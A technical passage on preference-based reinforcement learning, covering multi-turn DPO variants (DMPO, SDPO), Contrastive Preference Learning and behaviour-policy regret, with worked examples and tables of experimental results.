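In a conversation, the user's replies are part of the environment, and the model can't predict them exactly. Xiong and colleagues worked out what this does to the sum over a conversation. The values no longer cancel completely:

sum of rewards = V*(x) + sum of α log( π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ) + sum of ( V*(s′) − expected V*(s′) )

The last sum is the luck that Knox and colleagues exclude from their regret measure. The log-ratios add up to the optimal advantage whatever the user says, but to the partial return only when this luck is zero.

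Suppose a support assistant can either guess at a customer's problem or ask a question first. Guessing is worth 2. If the assistant asks, 30% of customers reply and it solves their problem, which is worth 10. The others leave, which is worth 0. Asking is therefore worth 3 on average, 1 more than guessing.

Judges who compare partial returns almost always prefer asking to guessing when the customer replied, but only 12% of the time when the customer left. Overall, they prefer asking 38% of the time. A loss built from log-ratios gives the question the same score whether the customer replied or left, so it fits a gap equal to the log-odds of the overall rate, about −0.48, and teaches the assistant to guess. Judges who follow optimal advantage prefer asking 73% of the time in both cases, and the same loss then fits the correct gap of 1.

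Xiong and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing a task without luck. Their models solved mathematics problems by writing code and reading its output, and the same code always gives the same output. They summed the log-ratios over the model's own turns and masked the program's output, since the model didn't write it. After several rounds of training on newly generated pairs, one seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 77.5% to 83.9% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

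Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization*, rely on the same condition for agents that fix software bugs. They compare complete attempts at the same bug and prefer an attempt that passes the tests to one that fails, so partial return and optimal advantage agree. They also add an entropy bonus to the objective to get varied attempts to choose from. If the reference policy writes one correct fix four times as often as another, DPO's optimal policy keeps that ratio. An entropy bonus as strong as the KL penalty lowers it to 2 to 1.

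Xiong and colleagues say that their loss is biased for conversations with people. They suggest training a value network to estimate the luck term and including the estimate in the loss, but leave this to future work. They note that this would make the distinction between direct methods and ordinary reinforcement learning less clear.

### Why the normaliser returns

*Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) explains the multi-turn problem in terms of the normaliser. If the one-step formula is applied at every turn, each turn's reward contains its own term α log Z(s). When two conversations with the same first state are compared, their first terms cancel, but the later terms differ because the conversations diverge.

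The normalisers are an obstacle for a method that assumes partial return in a random environment, but not in every task with several turns. With several turns, the formula holds for Q*, which includes the value of the next state. That value cancels the next turn's normaliser if the environment is deterministic and both conversations run to the end. The normalisers are also not a problem under the optimal-advantage model, because the advantage already has V*(s) subtracted at every turn.

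Shi and colleagues' remedy, DMPO, changes the penalty. It compares the two policies' occupancy measures, where d(s,a) is the discounted share of an agent's steps spent taking action a in state s. The optimum has the same form as before:

d*(s,a) = d_ref(s,a) × exp( r(s,a) / α ) / Z

This Z covers all states and actions together, so it is the same at every turn. A conversation with T turns therefore contains T copies of α log Z. Because conversations differ in length, Shi and colleagues divide each conversation's total by a discounted measure of its length so that the copies cancel. The unknown probabilities of the environment's responses also cancel, because both policies face the same environment.

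The result is the DPO loss with a weight on each turn's log-ratio. Early turns count more because they affect which states the agent reaches later. With γ = 0.9, the weights in a three-turn conversation are 1, 0.63 and 0.30. As γ approaches zero, only the first turn counts and the loss becomes ordinary DPO.

Dividing by length changes the quantity the judge is assumed to compare from total reward to average reward. In the corridor, a three-step exit and a five-step exit both average −1 per step, so the normalised model predicts that judges will be indifferent between them. Partial return and optimal advantage are both higher for the shorter route.

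The formula can also give an occupancy measure that no policy could produce. Suppose every conversation has two turns, and only the second earns a reward, of 2. With α = 1 and no discounting, the formula implies that 88% of all turns are second turns, but the share must be half. Shi and colleagues acknowledge the underlying problem, that each state contains the whole history before it. They call DMPO a good approximation and say that no loss can rigorously optimise the objective in multi-turn dynamic environments.

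### Newer multi-turn methods

In *SDPO*, Ma, Kong and colleagues (2025) object that DMPO applies the discount factor twice and normalises length without a rigorous proof. Their method keeps the occupancy measure but compares segments with equal numbers of turns, so the α log Z terms cancel without any division.

Segment-Level Direct Preference Optimization (SDPO) starts with a conversation that went badly and uses GPT-4o to find the turn where it went wrong. It then generates five new conversations from that point and keeps the best one if it beats the original. GPT-4o selects the segment of the new conversation that made the difference, and SDPO pairs it with a segment of the same length from the original. The loss sums the log-ratios in each segment with equal weights. The optimal-advantage model gives the same loss for these segments without an occupancy measure, and it doesn't need them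 to be the same length.

Ma and colleagues tested the methods on SOTOPIA, a set of simulated social situations such as negotiations. The table shows ratings for an eight-billion-parameter model, averaged over how well it achieved its goals and how well it maintained relationships.

| Training method | Pairs | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of expert conversations | None | 5.16 |
| DPO | Single turns | 5.34 |
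| ETO (DPO loss over whole conversations) | Whole conversations | 5.45 |
| DMPO | Same pairs as ETO | 5.43 |
| SDPO | Selected segments | 5.63 |

ETO and DMPO used the same pairs, so comparing them is the most direct test of DMPO's changes to the loss, which made almost no difference here. SDPO did better, but it changed both the data and the loss, and Ma and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to leaving out turns that contained no mistake. The results come from one test run per method.

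Other methods return to estimating long-term value. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) collects preferences between whole conversations in a random environment and learns a form of Q-function that accounts for the later effects of each action. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) trains a model to predict what users will do over several time horizons. It uses those predictions as preferences for training the dialogue policy, with a penalty for departing from a reference policy. In a live test, the trained policy improved long-term user retention, and it matched online reinforcement learning with a small fraction of the computation.

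If the candidate replies share a context, this approach reduces a long conversation to one-step comparisons, with a predicted value in place of the reward, and the normaliser cancels as in DPO. But a model fitted to observed user behaviour estimates how conversations go under the policies that produced the data, so its predictions are closer to Q^μ than to Q*. A reply can therefore get a low score because the old policy handled the next turn badly.

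## Contrastive Preference Learning: the policy in place of the advantage

When Knox and colleagues learned a reward function from regret, training was slow and unstable because V* and Q* changed with every update to the reward. Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL), which Hejna and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs neither function. It applies the identity behind DPO at every step of a segment, so it can train the policy directly on the comparisons.

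A more obvious plan would be to train a neural network to predict the advantage and then derive a policy from it. The trouble is that most functions of states and actions are not the optimal advantage of any task. In entropy-regularised reinforcement learning the optimal policy is exp( A*(s,a) / α ), and its probabilities must add up to one, so in every state

Σ exp( A*(s,a) / α ) = 1

Hejna and colleagues call this constraint intractable for a large network with continuous actions, such as the movements of a robot arm. A policy satisfies it automatically. They therefore train the policy and use the identity to calculate the advantage from it:

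A*(s,a) = α log π*(a|s)

A segment's score is then α times the sum of the log-probabilities that the policy gives to the recorded actions. For a preferred segment σ⁺ and a rejected segment σ⁻, the loss is

loss = −log logistic( Σ γ^t α log π(a|s) over σ⁺ − Σ γ^t α log π(a|s) over σ⁻ )

When γ < 1, the factor γ^t gives less weight to later steps. Hejna and colleagues set γ = 1 in their experiments, which weights all steps equally. They list the discount factor among the method's limitations, because the learner has to know how the judges discount, which people would find hard to communicate.

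In the corridor, with α = 0.5, the entropy-regularised optimum is close to the ordinary one:

| Action | Optimal probability | α log π* | Ordinary A* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step forward | 0.84 | −0.09 | 0 |
| Stand still | 0.14 | −1.00 | −1 |
| Step back | 0.02 | −1.91 | −2 |

Two steps forward score −0.17 in total and two steps back score −3.83, so the model predicts that 97% of judges will prefer the forward segment. With the ordinary advantage, the prediction is 98%.

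Each update needs only the recorded states and actions, the label and the policy's probabilities. The name comes from contrastive learning, in which a network learns to score a matching example above mismatched ones. If judges rank several segments instead of two, the CPL loss becomes a sum of InfoNCE losses, which are standard in that field.

### What unlimited comparisons recover

Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL recovers the optimal policy from unlimited comparisons. The result depends on several assumptions:

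- Judges follow the logistic rule exactly, and the scores they compare are the optimal advantages of the entropy-regularised task.
- The labels cover every pair of possible segments.
- The learner uses the judges' own discount factor and temperature α.
- The policy network can represent the optimal policy.

Comparing two segments that differ only in their last action shows why this works. If one ends with action a and the other with action b, everything before the last step cancels, so the share of judges who prefer each segment determines the difference between the advantages of a and b in that state. Labels for every such pair give the learner all the differences between actions in the state, and the advantages themselves are then fixed because the action probabilities must add up to one. The advantages in states that never come last in a segment can be found by working backwards. The published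 proof instead sums over a segment's last action, and as written that step is valid only without discounting.

CPL assumes more about judges than the identifiability theorem of Knox and colleagues, which assumes only that a majority prefers the segment with less regret. CPL converts the size of each majority into a ratio of probabilities, so it gets the ratio wrong if judges err at a different rate than the logistic rule predicts.

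### Every learned policy is optimal for some reward

Hejna and colleagues also prove that the advantage CPL learns is always the optimal advantage for some reward function, however little data it had. The proof uses α log π(a|s) itself as the reward. Another policy π′ then earns this reward plus its entropy bonus, which in each state averages

−α KL( π′ ‖ π )

This is never above zero and equals zero only when π′ is the same as π, so π is optimal.

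The constraint removes an error that affects separately learned advantages. In the corridor, adding 1.5 to every advantage made an agent that treated them as rewards stay forever. In CPL with α = 0.5, the same addition would multiply every probability by about 20, which is impossible because a policy's probabilities must sum to 1.

The result is a weak guarantee of good behaviour, though, because it holds for any policy that gives every action some probability. That includes an untrained policy that acts at random, which is optimal when all rewards are equal. Hejna and colleagues add that more preference data can only improve the implied estimate of the judges' reward, but the proof doesn't establish this for a finite set of noisy labels.

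Nor does a policy correspond to just one reward. Cho and colleagues show that the rewards for which π* is optimal are exactly those of the form

r(s,a) = α log π*(a|s) + β(s) − γ × (expected β of the next state)

where β can be any function of the state. In the corridor, setting β to −0.91 times the distance from the exit gives back the true reward of −1 per step, while setting β to zero gives the values in the third column of the table. Both rewards lead to the same policy, so CPL has no way to tell them apart.

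### DPO as a special case

The CPL loss is exactly the DPO loss when each segment is a single action, both segments start in the same state, the episode ends after that action, and a KL penalty replaces the entropy bonus. With the KL penalty, the log-probability becomes α log( π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ).

Hejna and colleagues make the same replacement at every step of longer segments, and describe the result as a multi-step generalisation of DPO. Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026) build on this version in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*. They train policies for simulated control tasks from comparisons of segments, and constrain the policy using labels that mark each segment as safe or unsafe. Kim and colleagues also replace α log π* with α log( π* / π_ref ) when they adapt behaviour-policy regret to language models.

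### Policies that the data can't distinguish

With limited data, many policies can fit the comparisons equally well. Hejna and colleagues illustrate this with a task that has one state and three actions. Judges compare only the first two actions and prefer each of them half the time. The loss is lowest when the policy gives those two actions equal probability, whatever that probability is. The policies [0.5, 0.5, 0] and [0.1, 0.1, 0.8] therefore have the same loss, 0.69 per comparison, although the second usually takes the third action, which no judge has seen.

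If the judges had always preferred the first action to the second, the loss would keep falling as the policy approached [1, 0, 0]. At that limit, the implied reward for the other two actions would be minus infinity, so the data are insufficient to fit the true policy.

Real tasks have far more state-action pairs than comparisons, so such ties are normal. In a dataset without near-duplicates, a policy can put most of its probability on unrecorded actions in every state without raising the loss.

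Long segments add another ambiguity. One label for a 64-step segment constrains only the total of its 64 scores, and *PAWS* points out that many ways of dividing this total among the steps fit the label equally well. A regret of 4 could come from one serious mistake or four small ones, and the learner can tell which only from other segments that share some of the same steps.

Hejna and colleagues break the first kind of tie by multiplying the rejected segment's score by a number λ between 0 and 1:

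loss = −log logistic( score of σ⁺ − λ × score of σ⁻ )

Raising the probabilities of both segments' actions by the same factor now lowers the loss, because the increase counts in full for the preferred segment and only partly for the rejected one. With α = 1 and λ = 0.5, the loss is 0.88 for [0.5, 0.5, 0] and 1.43 for [0.1, 0.1, 0.8]. The first policy minimizes the new loss.

Because of this caution, the third action gets no probability even if it is the best of the three. The regulariser also changes the learned policy even when data are unlimited. Suppose there are only two actions and 73% of judges prefer the first. The original loss gives that action a probability of 73%, as it should when α = 1, but with λ = 0.5 the probability is 75%. The convergence theorem therefore applies to the original loss and not to the one Hejna and colleagues used in their main experiments.

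They also started training with behaviour cloning, which teaches a policy to copy the recorded actions. This helped in some tasks and hurt in others. They suggest it helps when unfamiliar actions are especially harmful.

### What the entropy bonus does to regret

An optimal action has zero regret in ordinary reinforcement learning, but it usually has positive regret in the entropy-regularised version, because V*(s) includes a bonus for choosing at random in the current state. Q*(s,a) leaves out this bonus because the action has already been chosen.

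Suppose that four actions are equally good. The optimal policy takes each with probability 1/4, so whichever one the agent takes scores

α log(1/4) = −1.39α

The score is negative even though the agent has done nothing wrong. If only one action is any good, the optimal policy takes it almost every time, and that action's score is close to zero. On average, the regret of an optimal agent in a state is α times the entropy of its policy there, so the model penalizes the agent for having several good options as if it had made mistakes.

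With α = 0.1, the value Hejna and colleagues used, the penalty is 0.14 per step. Suppose two segments each last ten steps. The first crosses open ground, with four equally good actions at each step. The second goes through a narrow passage, with one good action at each step, and includes one mistake with a regret of 1. Ordinary regret is 0 for the first segment and 1 for the second, so 73% of judges should prefer the first. The entropy-regularised scores are −1.39 and −1.00, so CPL's model predicts that 60% will prefer the second, despite the mistake. Over 64 steps of open ground, the penalty grows to 8.9.

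If real judges follow ordinary regret, CPL can't fit all their answers. They would choose equally often between a good action on open ground and a good action in the passage. To match that, the policy would have to take the good action in the passage only a quarter of the time. Comparisons between actions inside the passage push that probability back up, so the fitted policy is a compromise that more labels won't correct. The distortion is small when α is small and segments are short, and it largely cancels when both segments pass through similar states. The delivery-van study measured ordinary regret, so its support for the regret model applies to CPL only to the extent that the two versions of regret agree.

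A reference policy doesn't necessarily help. If π_ref chooses uniformly among four actions, a step on open ground scores 0 and a good step in the passage scores +1.39α, so the gap is the same as before. The gap closes only if π_ref already favours the good action in the passage, because then π* barely differs from π_ref in either place.

The problem took another form in the robot experiments. There the policy was a Gaussian distribution with a fixed spread, so its entropy was the same in every state, and the log-probability reduced to minus the squared distance between the policy's output and the recorded action:

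log π(a|s) = −‖ π(s) − a ‖²

A policy of this kind can't represent two separate good actions. Suppose a car faces an obstacle and can steer left (−1), steer right (+1), or go straight (0) and crash. Steering right scores higher than crashing only if the policy's output is above 0.5, and steering left does so only if the output is below −0.5, so no output ranks both above crashing. This breaks the theorem's assumption that the network can represent the optimal policy.

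### The robot-arm experiments of 2023

Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on six tasks from MetaWorld, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm opens, presses, slides or picks up objects. For each task they trained a policy to a target success rate of about 50%, though the actual rates ranged from 16% to 60%. They recorded 2,500 episodes of each policy with random noise added to its actions, and drew 64-step segments from the recordings. They also made each task's goal visible to the policy and varied the arm's starting position, which they found necessary for good regret labels.

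The labels came from a critic rather than from people. The critic was the learned value function of a second, expert policy, trained to a 100% success rate with Soft Actor-Critic, an entropy-regularised algorithm. The negated regret of each segment was estimated as its reward plus V* at the end minus V* at the start, where V* was the average of Q* over 64 actions sampled from the expert policy. This average leaves out the entropy bonus that V* should include, but over an undiscounted segment the omissions cancel except at the two ends. Three other estimators that should be equivalent in theory produced different labels in practice, and the chosen one usually agreed best with the others.

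One kind of dataset was dense, with 2,500 segments and a label for every pair, about 3.1 million labels in all. Sorting the 2,500 segments would take about 25,000 comparisons even if none were wrong. The other kind was sparse, with 20,000 segments in 10,000 pairs.

The main competing method, Preference-based Implicit Q-Learning (P-IQL), fits a reward to the comparisons and then runs an offline reinforcement learning algorithm, which learns from the fixed dataset without trying new actions. P-IQL assumes partial return, so when trained on regret labels, it uses an estimate of the optimal advantage as its reward. Knox and colleagues had shown that using the optimal advantage this way is harmless if the estimate is exact, and Hejna and colleagues extend the result to the entropy-regularised case. The wrong preference model therefore didn't put P-IQL at a disadvantage. The experiments compare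 two ways of learning from regret labels, so they can't show whether people judge by regret.

The table gives success rates in percent, with P-IQL first and CPL second. The policy received positions as numbers in the "states" columns and small pictures in the "images" columns.

| Task | Data policy | States, dense | States, sparse | Images, dense | Images, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bin Picking | 55.6 | 70.6 / 80.0 | 75.0 / 83.2 | 83.7 / 80.0 | 80.0 / 78.5 |
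| Button Press | 15.6 | 16.2 / 24.5 | 19.5 / 29.8 | 22.1 / 27.5 | 27.2 / 31.3 |
| Door Open | 54.0 | 69.0 / 80.0 | 79.0 / 77.9 | 68.0 / 73.6 | 74.8 / 70.2 |
| Drawer Open | 60.1 | 71.1 / 83.6 | 76.2 / 79.1 | 76.0 / 80.3 | 80.3 / 79.5 |
| Plate Slide | 34.4 | 49.6 / 61.1 | 55.5 / 56.4 | 51.2 / 57.3 | 54.8 / 61.0 |
| Sweep Into | 42.3 | 60.6 / 70.4 | 73.4 / 81.2 | 67.7 / 68.3 | 72.5 / 72.0 |
| Average | 43.6 | 56.2 / 66.6 | 63.1 / 67.9 | 61.5 / 64.5 | 64.9 / 65.4 |

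CPL led most clearly with states and dense labels, by 8 to 13 points on every task. With images and sparse labels the methods were about even, though P-IQL was slightly ahead on four of the six tasks. Hejna and colleagues attribute P-IQL's improvement with images to data augmentation, which randomly shifts each image and probably helps the value functions P-IQL has to learn.

Contrastive Preference Learning suggests that dense labels suit CPL because it learns from the contrast between segments. But part of CPL's lead over P-IQL may come from how P-IQL was trained. The experiments tuned every method on 10,000 comparisons and kept those settings while varying the number of comparisons on a fixed set of 5,000 segments. On Door Open, P-IQL's reward network fitted the labels almost perfectly with 2 comparisons per segment, but its loss was about 0.16 with 16. Training the reward network longer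 might have narrowed the gap.

CPL also beat imitation. Copying the best 10% of the recordings, as ranked by the true reward, succeeded 48% of the time on average. Copying all segments and then the preferred ones succeeded 51% of the time with dense labels. PPO reached 60% with the same labels, but it collected 3.84 million additional steps in the simulator.

Every figure for a learned policy is the peak of a training curve, averaged over four runs with state inputs or three with image inputs. Finding that peak requires repeated tests in the simulator, which someone with only a fixed dataset couldn't run. All methods were scored this way, but using the peak matters particularly for CPL because supervised methods can overfit if trained too long.

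The savings in computation are easier to establish. CPL trains only a policy, while P-IQL also trains a reward function, a Q-function and a value function. In the image experiments, CPL had 2.1 million parameters and took 10.2 hours to train, compared with 9.6 million and 16.5 hours for P-IQL. However, CPL needs a lot of memory because every update processes whole segments. In the state experiments, a batch of 96 comparisons contained 12,288 steps.

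These results set the standard for reward-free methods on robot tasks, but CPL performed worse than P-IQL on average in re-runs by Cho and colleagues in 2025 and by *PAWS* in 2026.

### Human labels

A smaller experiment used human comparisons of simulated walking and hopping robots from D4RL, a collection of fixed datasets for reinforcement learning. Each "expert" dataset had 100 labels and each "replay" dataset had 500. An earlier project collected the labels to test Preference Transformer, which learns a reward with a transformer network and then applies the same offline algorithm as P-IQL.

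Because few labels were available, Hejna and colleagues first trained a network to predict which of two whole segments a person would prefer. They used its predictions to label many more pairs, and trained CPL on those. The policy therefore learned mostly from predicted preferences, including any errors in them. In the scores below, 0 is random behaviour and 100 is expert behaviour.

| Dataset | Human labels | P-IQL | Preference Transformer | CPL |
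|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-Medium-Expert | 100 | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| Walker-Medium-Replay | 500 | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |
| Hopper-Medium-Expert | 100 | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Hopper-Medium-Replay | 500 | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |

CPL won by a wide margin on Hopper-Medium-Expert and failed on Walker-Medium-Replay. Hejna and colleagues suggest that the Walker labels don't follow regret. The people who collected those labels said that a single person did the labelling, using rules planned in advance. Their explanation is plausible, since someone who applies fixed rules may not be judging how good each decision was, but Hejna and colleagues didn't compare the labels with regret.

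The data may also have contributed. D4RL's replay datasets were recorded throughout a policy's training, so they mix clumsy early behaviour with more skilled behaviour, whereas each MetaWorld dataset came from a single policy. CPL scores an action the same way whichever policy took it. But CPL beat P-IQL on Hopper-Medium-Replay, which has the same kind of mixture, so the mixture alone doesn't explain the failure.

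## Regret of the policy that produced the data

Contrastive Preference Learning gives a recorded action the same score whichever policy took it. Cho and colleagues argue that this is a mistake because optimal advantage doesn't account for which policy produced a segment, so a method that uses it implicitly treats every segment as if an optimal policy had produced it. Offline datasets often mix recordings from policies of very different skill, usually without policy labels, so the objection could apply to much of the existing data.

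One proposed score depends on the behaviour policy. A task with two moves, no randomness and no discounting shows how it differs from the other measures.

- Action L pays 0 and leads to a fork, where the right move pays 10 and the wrong move pays 0.
- Action R pays 1 and leads to a state with a single move, which pays 2.

The best plan is L followed by the right move, which returns 10. R always returns 3. But the behaviour policy μ makes the right move only one time in ten, so its average return after L is 1, and it would do better with R.

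Behaviour-policy regret, V*(s) − Q^μ(s,a), is the best return available from a state minus the average return μ gets after taking the action. At the start V* is 10, so the regret is 10 − 1 = 9 for L and 10 − 3 = 7 for R. If judges see only the first move, the three preference models predict the following.

| Measure | Score of L | Score of R | Judges who prefer L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 0 | 1 | 27% |
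| Optimal advantage | 0 | −7 | 99.9% |
| Negated behaviour-policy regret | −9 | −7 | 12% |

R has the higher partial return because its reward comes sooner. L has the higher optimal advantage because it is the better start for an agent that plays well afterwards. R has the lower behaviour-policy regret because μ will probably fail to use the opportunity that L creates.

At the fork only one move remains, so the right move scores 0 and the wrong one scores −10 under both kinds of regret.

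### Likelihood mismatch

Likelihood mismatch is the error of attributing differences between behaviour policies to chance. Cho and colleagues illustrate it with a choice between two states. Recordings from an optimal policy make the first state look better, with a score of 20, while recordings from a weaker policy make the second look better, with a score of 10. If the recordings have policy labels, the learner can infer that the weaker policy made poor use of the first state. Without labels, the learner treats all the recordings as coming from one policy, attributes the contradiction to randomness in the environment, and can wrongly conclude that the second state is better.

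Suppose that judges in the L/R task follow behaviour-policy regret and see only the first moves of μ, so 12% prefer L. In another task, L leads to a 10% chance of a reward of 10, whatever the agent does next. L is then worth 1 and R is worth 3, so the best action is R. Judges who watch an optimal agent in this second task also prefer L 12% of the time. The labels have the same distribution in both tasks, but the best action is L in the first and R in the second. Kim and colleagues call this problem "MDP indistinguishability", where an MDP (Markov decision process) is the formal description of a task.

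Mixed data cause a similar failure. Suppose half of the recordings of L come from an expert who always finds the right move, and half come from μ. Judges who know which agent they are watching prefer the expert's L to R 99.9% of the time, and μ's L to R 12% of the time. Overall, they prefer L 56% of the time. A learner without policy labels fits one score to L and estimates its lead over R as 0.24 instead of the true 7. If three quarters of the recordings of L came from μ, the judges would prefer L only 34% of the time, and the learner would choose R even though L is still the better action.

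With policy labels, the learner can recover L's lead of 7 from either group of recordings. The lead appears directly in the expert's recordings. In μ's recordings, L is behind by 2, so the learner adds back the 9 that μ loses on average at the fork and gets 7.

In all these cases the recording stops before the fork. If it included one more move, it would show that the right move earns 10 and the wrong move earns 0, and the learner would have no reason to attribute the difference to chance.

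### The policy deviation theorem

To train a policy directly on comparisons, an algorithm needs to write behaviour-policy regret in terms of action probabilities. V* and Q* already have such a form in entropy-regularised reinforcement learning, but Q^μ is the value of a different policy. Cho and colleagues link it to the optimal policy with what they call the policy deviation theorem:

Q*(s,a) − Q^μ(s,a) = α × E[ Σ γ^l KL( μ(·|s_l) ‖ π*(·|s_l) ) ], summed over l = 1, 2, 3, …

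Here s₁, s₂ and so on are the states the agent visits if it takes action a in state s and then follows μ, and E is the average over those futures. The theorem equates the loss from following μ with the distance between μ and the optimal policy in those later states. The sum starts at l = 1 because the agent has already chosen a in the current state.

The published proof defines an operator on Q-functions, shows that it has a unique fixed point, and checks that the formula is that fixed point. Expanding the difference one step at a time gives a shorter proof.

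1. The optimal policy satisfies Q*(s,a) = V*(s) + α log π*(a|s). Averaging over the actions μ would take and adding μ's entropy bonus gives V*(s) − α KL( μ ‖ π* ).
2. V^μ(s) is the average of Q^μ under μ plus the same entropy bonus. Subtracting it from V*(s) cancels the bonus, so V*(s) − V^μ(s) equals α KL( μ ‖ π* ) plus the average of Q* − Q^μ under μ.
3. Q* and Q^μ include the same immediate reward and lead to the same next states. Their difference is therefore γ times the average of V* − V^μ over the next state.
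4. Substituting the result of step 2 into step 3 produces one divergence term and another difference Q* − Q^μ, one move later. Repeating the substitution produces the whole sum. What is left over vanishes when the episode ends, or shrinks to nothing under discounting if it never does.

With α = 1, the optimal policy in the L/R task takes the correct move at the fork 99.995% of the time. The divergence of μ from this policy is 8.67, so L is worth 8.67 less under μ than under the optimal policy. This loss is slightly less than 9 because μ gets an entropy bonus of 0.33 for acting randomly. With α = 0.1, the loss is 8.97. After R there is only one possible move, so μ can't deviate and the loss is zero.

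Combining the theorem with the identity for the optimal advantage gives the score used in training:

negated regret = α log π*(a|s) − α × (discounted future divergence of μ from π*)

The first term is the score in Contrastive Preference Learning. The second corrects for the behaviour policy μ, and calculating it requires the probabilities that μ gave to its actions. Kim and colleagues prove the same theorem with a reference policy, which changes only the first term.

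The mathematics behind the theorem was largely known. A "soft sub-optimality" lemma expresses V* − V^μ as a discounted sum of the same divergences. *A Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Entropy Regularization* (2021) lists this lemma among standard results and refers readers to *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020), among others, for proofs. Step 3 turns the lemma, which is about states, into a result about actions. Cho and colleagues cite related results for single decisions and for token-by-token generation, where nothing is random. Their contribution was to use the formula as a score for preferences.

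They also point out that behaviour-policy regret depends only on the two policies, whereas many different rewards can make the same policy optimal. Suppose that L gave a reward of 4 immediately, and the rewards for the two moves at the fork were each 4 lower. Every complete episode would have the same return as before. The partial return of L would rise from 0 to 4 and exceed that of R, but the regret of L would still be 9. This stability is a good reason to prefer regret to partial return, but it doesn't favour either kind of regret over the other, since the optimal advantage of L also stays at 0.

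### Learning with the wrong kind of regret

The two kinds of regret lead to different policies when judges use one and the learner assumes the other. Suppose the learner has unlimited labels for single moves and knows how often μ finds the right move. Under both kinds of regret, the right move is better than the wrong one by 10, so any learner will get the fork right, but it can still choose wrongly between L and R.

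If judges follow behaviour-policy regret but the learner assumes optimal advantage, the learner finds R better by 2 and takes it. It earns 3 instead of 10 because it never reaches the fork, although it has learned the right move there. Contrastive Preference Learning with α = 1 would take R 88% of the time.

The opposite mismatch occurs when the judges follow optimal advantage and the learner assumes behaviour-policy regret. The labels put L ahead by 7. The learner treats this as L's lead when μ plays badly afterwards, so it adds 9 for μ's mistakes and concludes that L is ahead by 16. It still chooses correctly here, but the exaggerated lead can cause a wrong choice in other tasks. If the sure payment after R were 12 instead of 2, R would return 13 and be the best action. The labels would then put L behind by 3, but the learner would add 9, put L ahead by 6 and choose it.

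| Return from R | Judges follow | Learner assumes | Estimated lead of L | Learned action | Return earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Behaviour-policy regret | Optimal advantage | −2 | R | 3 |
| 3 | Optimal advantage | Behaviour-policy regret | 16 | L | 10 |
| 13 | Behaviour-policy regret | Optimal advantage | −12 | R | 13 |
| 13 | Optimal advantage | Behaviour-policy regret | 6 | L | 10 |

A learner that wrongly assumes optimal advantage undervalues actions that μ followed up badly, while one that wrongly assumes behaviour-policy regret overvalues them. When the assumption matches how the judges compare actions, the learner finds the best action in both versions of the task.

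Fitting a reward function doesn't avoid the problem. Knox and colleagues showed that the optimal advantage can safely serve as a reward, because the best action in every state scores zero. Behaviour-policy regret lacks this property. If an algorithm treats the negated regrets in the original task as rewards, L followed by the correct move totals −9 + 0 = −9, while R totals −7, so the algorithm chooses R.

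### What optimal advantage counts

These examples show that the objection matters if judges take the behaviour policy into account, but not that optimal advantage overlooks bad play. The following check is original analysis, not from Cho and colleagues.

Cho and colleagues show that their loss reduces to that of Contrastive Preference Learning if an optimal policy produced the preferred segments. The two scores agree under that condition, but Contrastive Preference Learning doesn't assume it. Its score, the optimal advantage, assumes optimal play only after each action, so Q*(s,a) is well defined even for a terrible action by a terrible policy. Each later step in the recording has its own score.

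The performance difference lemma makes this precise. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, studied how to improve a policy without making it worse on the way, and *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) names their paper as one of the first to state the lemma. For any two policies π and μ that start in the same state,

V^μ(s₀) − V^π(s₀) = E[ Σ γ^t A^π(s_t, a_t) ]

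where the average is over episodes played by μ. The difference in value between the policies is the total advantage, measured against π, of the actions μ takes.

Let π be the optimal policy and fix the first action a₀. Changing the signs gives

V*(s₀) − Q^μ(s₀,a₀) = E[ Σ −γ^t A*(s_t, a_t) ]

The left side is the behaviour-policy regret of the first step. The right side is the average optimal-advantage regret summed to the end of the episode. The proof uses the same cancellation that simplified regret in deterministic tasks, but applies it to averages, which leaves V* at the start minus the return that μ collects. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) writes out the cancellation for two arbitrary policies.

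In the L/R task, an episode in which μ takes L and then the correct move has a total optimal-advantage regret of 0. If μ makes the wrong move after L, the total is 10. μ makes the wrong move nine times in ten, so the average is 9, which is the behaviour-policy regret of L. Optimal-advantage regret summed over a complete episode therefore includes μ's later mistakes, but only in the episodes where they occur. Behaviour-policy regret instead assigns the average loss from those mistakes to every episode that begins the same way.

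The policy deviation theorem is the entropy-regularised version of this relationship. In each later state, α times the divergence of μ from π* equals the average regret of μ's action, measured by the optimal advantage, minus μ's entropy bonus.

A learner can therefore get the right answer from μ's complete episodes without policy labels, as long as judges follow optimal advantage. Judges prefer L and the right move to R 99.9% of the time, but prefer L and the wrong move to R only 5% of the time. Because μ usually makes the wrong move, episodes that begin with L win just 14% of their comparisons with R. A learner that scored only first moves would choose R. A learner that scores every move can attribute L's losses to the wrong move that follows. It fits scores of 0 to L, −7 to R and −10 to the wrong move, so it chooses L.

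### Counting the same mistake more than once

Cho and colleagues and Kim and colleagues both calculate a behaviour-policy regret for every step and add them up over the segment. But each step's regret already includes the average return lost through μ's later actions, so the sum counts later mistakes more than once.

| Complete episode played by μ | Return | Sum of optimal advantages | Sum of negated behaviour-policy regrets |
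|---|---|---|---|
| L, then the right move | 10 | 0 | −9 |
| L, then the wrong move | 0 | −10 | −19 |
| R, then its only move | 3 | −7 | −7 |

The summed score ranks the episode that returns 10 below the one that returns 3, so the model predicts that only 12% of judges will prefer the better episode, even though they have seen all of it. Partial return and optimal advantage both predict 99.9%. L followed by the right move scores −9 because μ usually makes the wrong move after L, although it didn't in this recording. When μ does make the wrong move, the total regret of 19 is the sum of the 9 it was expected to lose and the 10 it then lost.

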